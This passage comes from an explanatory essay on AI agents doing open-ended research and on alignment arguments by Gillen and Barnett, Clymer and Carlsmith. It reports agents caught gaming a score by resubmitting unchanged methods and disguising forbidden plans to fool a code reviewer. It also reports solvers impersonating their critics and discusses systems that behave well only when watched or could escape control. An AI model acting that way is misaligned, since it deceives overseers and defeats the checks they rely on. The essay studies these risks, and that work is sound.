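The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three shares, is about 0.43. If it closes none of the gap on one test, the geometric mean is zero however well it does on the others, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the fault in only one setting. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

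For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents never saw. It mostly worked in longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked to improve the score on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, much as CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal when the coin was always in the same place.

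Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and published on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Starting a group of agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

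Chen and colleagues stress that the comparison is not direct. The agents revised their ideas many times after seeing results, which the people couldn't do. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how good the method is. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The study does show that agents can test many promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the people received.

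A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing their code would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve that same score, so this experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the main one.

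### How new the work was

Among the four degrees of novelty, proving an open conjecture is a new instance of a familiar task, though an extremely hard one. The proof would be new to everyone, but the request to prove a statement is not. Nobody knows the method, but the Lean statement already defines what the person wants, at least as far as truth is concerned.

The work on the ten faults comes closer to a new combination of familiar parts. The agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers in 98 per cent of their methods against sycophancy, which builds on earlier published work, and used another established technique in 95 per cent of their methods against power-seeking. People had already chosen and defined the faults and had built and validated the tests, so the agents had to find a method but mostly did not have to decide what counted as success. Chen and colleagues acknowledge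 that their approach cannot be used on a fault that is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

On the NeurIPS questions, the agents had to do more of that work themselves, deciding which evidence would settle the matter and whether they had it yet. They made their worst mistakes in these decisions. The studies used different models, budgets and kinds of problem, so they don't establish that AI systems do well whenever someone can measure success and badly whenever nobody can. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain the difference in results, since a conjecture that experts have failed to prove for decades is hardly easier than an ordinary conference paper. Lack of practice is more plausible. Developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems with checkable answers, but they have far fewer judgements of whether a research project is going well.

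A reliable automatic judge of research could supply that practice. The Kirgis study doesn't show that its AI reviewers are reliable. They turned down most of the bad drafts, but both projects produced bad papers, so a reviewer that rejects almost everything could have had the same result. Training against an imperfect judge also teaches a system to win the judge's approval, as happened with the solvers that impersonated their critics.

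### Science on the scale of curing cancer

Gillen and Barnett argued in 2024 that current methods of directing AI systems would fail on much larger research projects, comparable to curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which would take many people years. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome, for instance a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

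The obstacles to such an outcome are many, varied and unforeseen, so a system that gets past all of them must be able to work out, each time, which actions still lead to the outcome. Gillen and Barnett conclude that such a system will behave roughly as if it pursues outcomes and treats actions as means. They count a goal as being only about outcomes if, once we know the final state of the world, learning which actions led there tells us nothing more about whether the goal was met. A rule such as "always follow this procedure" is not such a goal, and rules like it become harder to write when nobody can predict the obstacles.

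The system must also learn new facts and skills during the research, so it will change after its training and meet situations that its training didn't cover. Training on behaviour is consistent with many possible goals, just as the sorted invoices were consistent with two rules. A system with an unintended goal would then work for years, with many chances to do something irreversible, before anyone noticed. Soares's argument about capability outrunning alignment is similar, but Gillen and Barnett derive the danger from the nature of the research.

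The step from "can do novel science" to "pursues outcomes by whatever works" is the most doubtful part of this argument. OpenAI's model apparently produced original proofs in short sessions, each with a narrow request and a narrow output. People might be able to divide other large projects into similar pieces and check each one separately. Gillen and Barnett would answer that much of a large project can't be divided beforehand, because each discovery changes what comes next. The NeurIPS experiments support them on this point, since the agents had no trouble with individual pieces of work but failed at choosing which to do next.

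The same agents stopped early, left money unspent and accepted defeat, whereas the argument predicts that capable systems will be determined. Skill at research and the determined pursuit of outcomes may be separate, or the agents may have lacked both. The evidence against Gillen and Barnett would be much stronger if a system did well at open research and still kept to its page limits and stopped when told to. They present their conclusion as the likely result of current methods and concede that mistakes in their report could change it dramatically.

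### Training for research that the trainers cannot do

Gillen and Barnett count AI alignment research among the hard tasks, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to have AI systems do it. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025), Josh Clymer considers how people could train an AI system to do alignment research beyond their own ability.

This kind of training needs demonstrations or judgements. Trainers who can't do the research can't demonstrate it, so they have to judge it, perhaps with help from AI or by relying on a strong model to outperform the weaker teacher that trains it. The plan is most likely to fail here, because both methods have worked best where somebody already had the correct answers and could check whether the method was working.

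In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry that AI systems could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Developers would then trust the next system because of work that doesn't justify trusting it. The paper sets aside cases where the AI system sabotages the research or where everyone knows it has found no solution. The argument depends on important parts of alignment research being hard to judge, which seems likely, and on the errors being systematic. Scattered errors would be less dangerous, because independent checks would tend to catch them.

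Experts could easily see the faults in the rejected NeurIPS papers, so those papers were not dangerous in this sense. The withdrawn mathematics manuscripts are a closer parallel, since two of them failed only because they relied on a third. OpenAI was able to find the sign error within a day because mathematicians agree on what a valid step is. But an error in an argument that a system is safe might go unnoticed until people relied on the system.

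Shadow evaluations suggest a partial remedy. Trainers could use questions that people have answered but not published, so that the judges know more than the system even though the work is open-ended. This would give a training signal on research that is new to the system, and developers could then test whether the improvement carried over to questions that nobody had answered. It would take a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because careful grading takes experts days, and training a model would probably need thousands of judgements.

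### From safe mistakes to dangerous ones

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides the situations an AI system can face into safe inputs, where it can't do catastrophic harm whatever it does, and dangerous inputs, where it could, for example by escaping human control for good. Developers can test a system on safe inputs, correct it and try again, but they need it to behave well the first time on dangerous inputs. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

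His approach has four parts:

1. Make sure that the system follows instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, meaning that it doesn't behave well on safe inputs only so that people will trust it with dangerous ones.
3. Make sure that it keeps following instructions when the inputs become dangerous.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful behaviour.

Carlsmith considers the last part comparatively easy, because sabotage or an attempt to seize power would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instruction. This is plausible for extreme cases, but it doesn't cover the smaller side effects of an unfamiliar project, which nobody knows to forbid. He worries more about the first three parts, and presents them as a way of organising the problem rather than a finished plan.

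The division makes the problem more manageable. A system only needs to behave well in the situations it will actually face. If it has honestly learned to follow instructions, whether it will still follow them on dangerous inputs is an ordinary question about generalization, which developers can study by testing similar shifts between safe inputs. For instance, they could train a system on short projects with small budgets and test whether it still keeps to its limits on longer projects with larger budgets.

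But the first part already requires people to judge whether the system has followed an instruction. They can do this for a Lean proof, but they may not be able to for research beyond their understanding, even when a mistake couldn't lead to anything terrible. Carlsmith calls this a key open question. He also points out that some safe inputs aren't available, since nobody can yet test how a system would behave after someone had cured cancer, and that safe inputs become scarcer as systems become more capable. For example, a system good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most ordinary computers.

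He is more optimistic about the consequences of imperfect training. A system that developers accidentally reward for cheating may learn to cheat on its tasks, but that does not mean it will try to take over the world when it gets the chance. Experiments could establish which flaws in training lead to which kinds of behaviour.

### Trust one task at a time

Carlsmith thinks that a first success on dangerous inputs would be meaningful evidence about an approach, and that the resulting system could help with the next step. This suggests people could extend their trust through a series of similar tasks. For example, a laboratory might let an AI system reproduce known experiments, then vary them, then design new ones in the same field, and only later choose its own questions.

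We can calculate how strong the evidence from a clean record is in the simplest case, where tasks are independent and the system fails seriously in a share *p* of them. The probability that it completes *n* tasks without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tasks without a serious failure, a failure rate above 1 per cent is hard to believe, but a rate of half a per cent is still quite possible. A rate of half a per cent may be good enough for experiments in a sealed laboratory, but it is far too high where one failure would be a catastrophe.

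The calculation also assumes that the next task comes from the same source as the earlier ones, and a novel task doesn't. Small steps keep each task similar to the one before it, but after fifty of them the system may be doing something that has little in common with the first task. The small chances of failure also add up, as they do in a plan with thirty steps. The method works best if people can check each result thoroughly before going further. They would eventually reach research they can't check, and the record until then would cover only research that they were able to check.

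A more serious objection is that a system may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Suppose one candidate system always follows instructions, and another follows them only when it believes people are checking. Both do equally well on every supervised task, so a run of successes favours neither, just as the clerk's invoices favoured neither rule. This is true however gradually the tasks change.

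Only a task on which the two systems act differently would tell them apart, and it works only if the system being tested doesn't know it is being observed. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding one from capable models is increasingly infeasible. Chen and colleagues, who had Sonnet 5 retrain Opus 4.8, rejected any method that made Opus 4.8 more aware of being tested. This keeps retraining from increasing that awareness but does not remove whatever awareness the model already had.

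Developers can also look for evidence inside the system. The agents that tried to slip forbidden plans past the code reviewer wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, and a monitor read it. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more careful one might leave no such record. Carlsmith hopes for better ways to examine a network's internal workings, and for behavioural testing on a scale that would be impossible with people. Developers can run an AI system through a vast number of harmless situations, changing one detail at a time to find out which ones affect its behaviour. Such tests could show whether the system acts differently when it sees signs that someone is watching, provided it doesn't recognise the whole experiment as a test.
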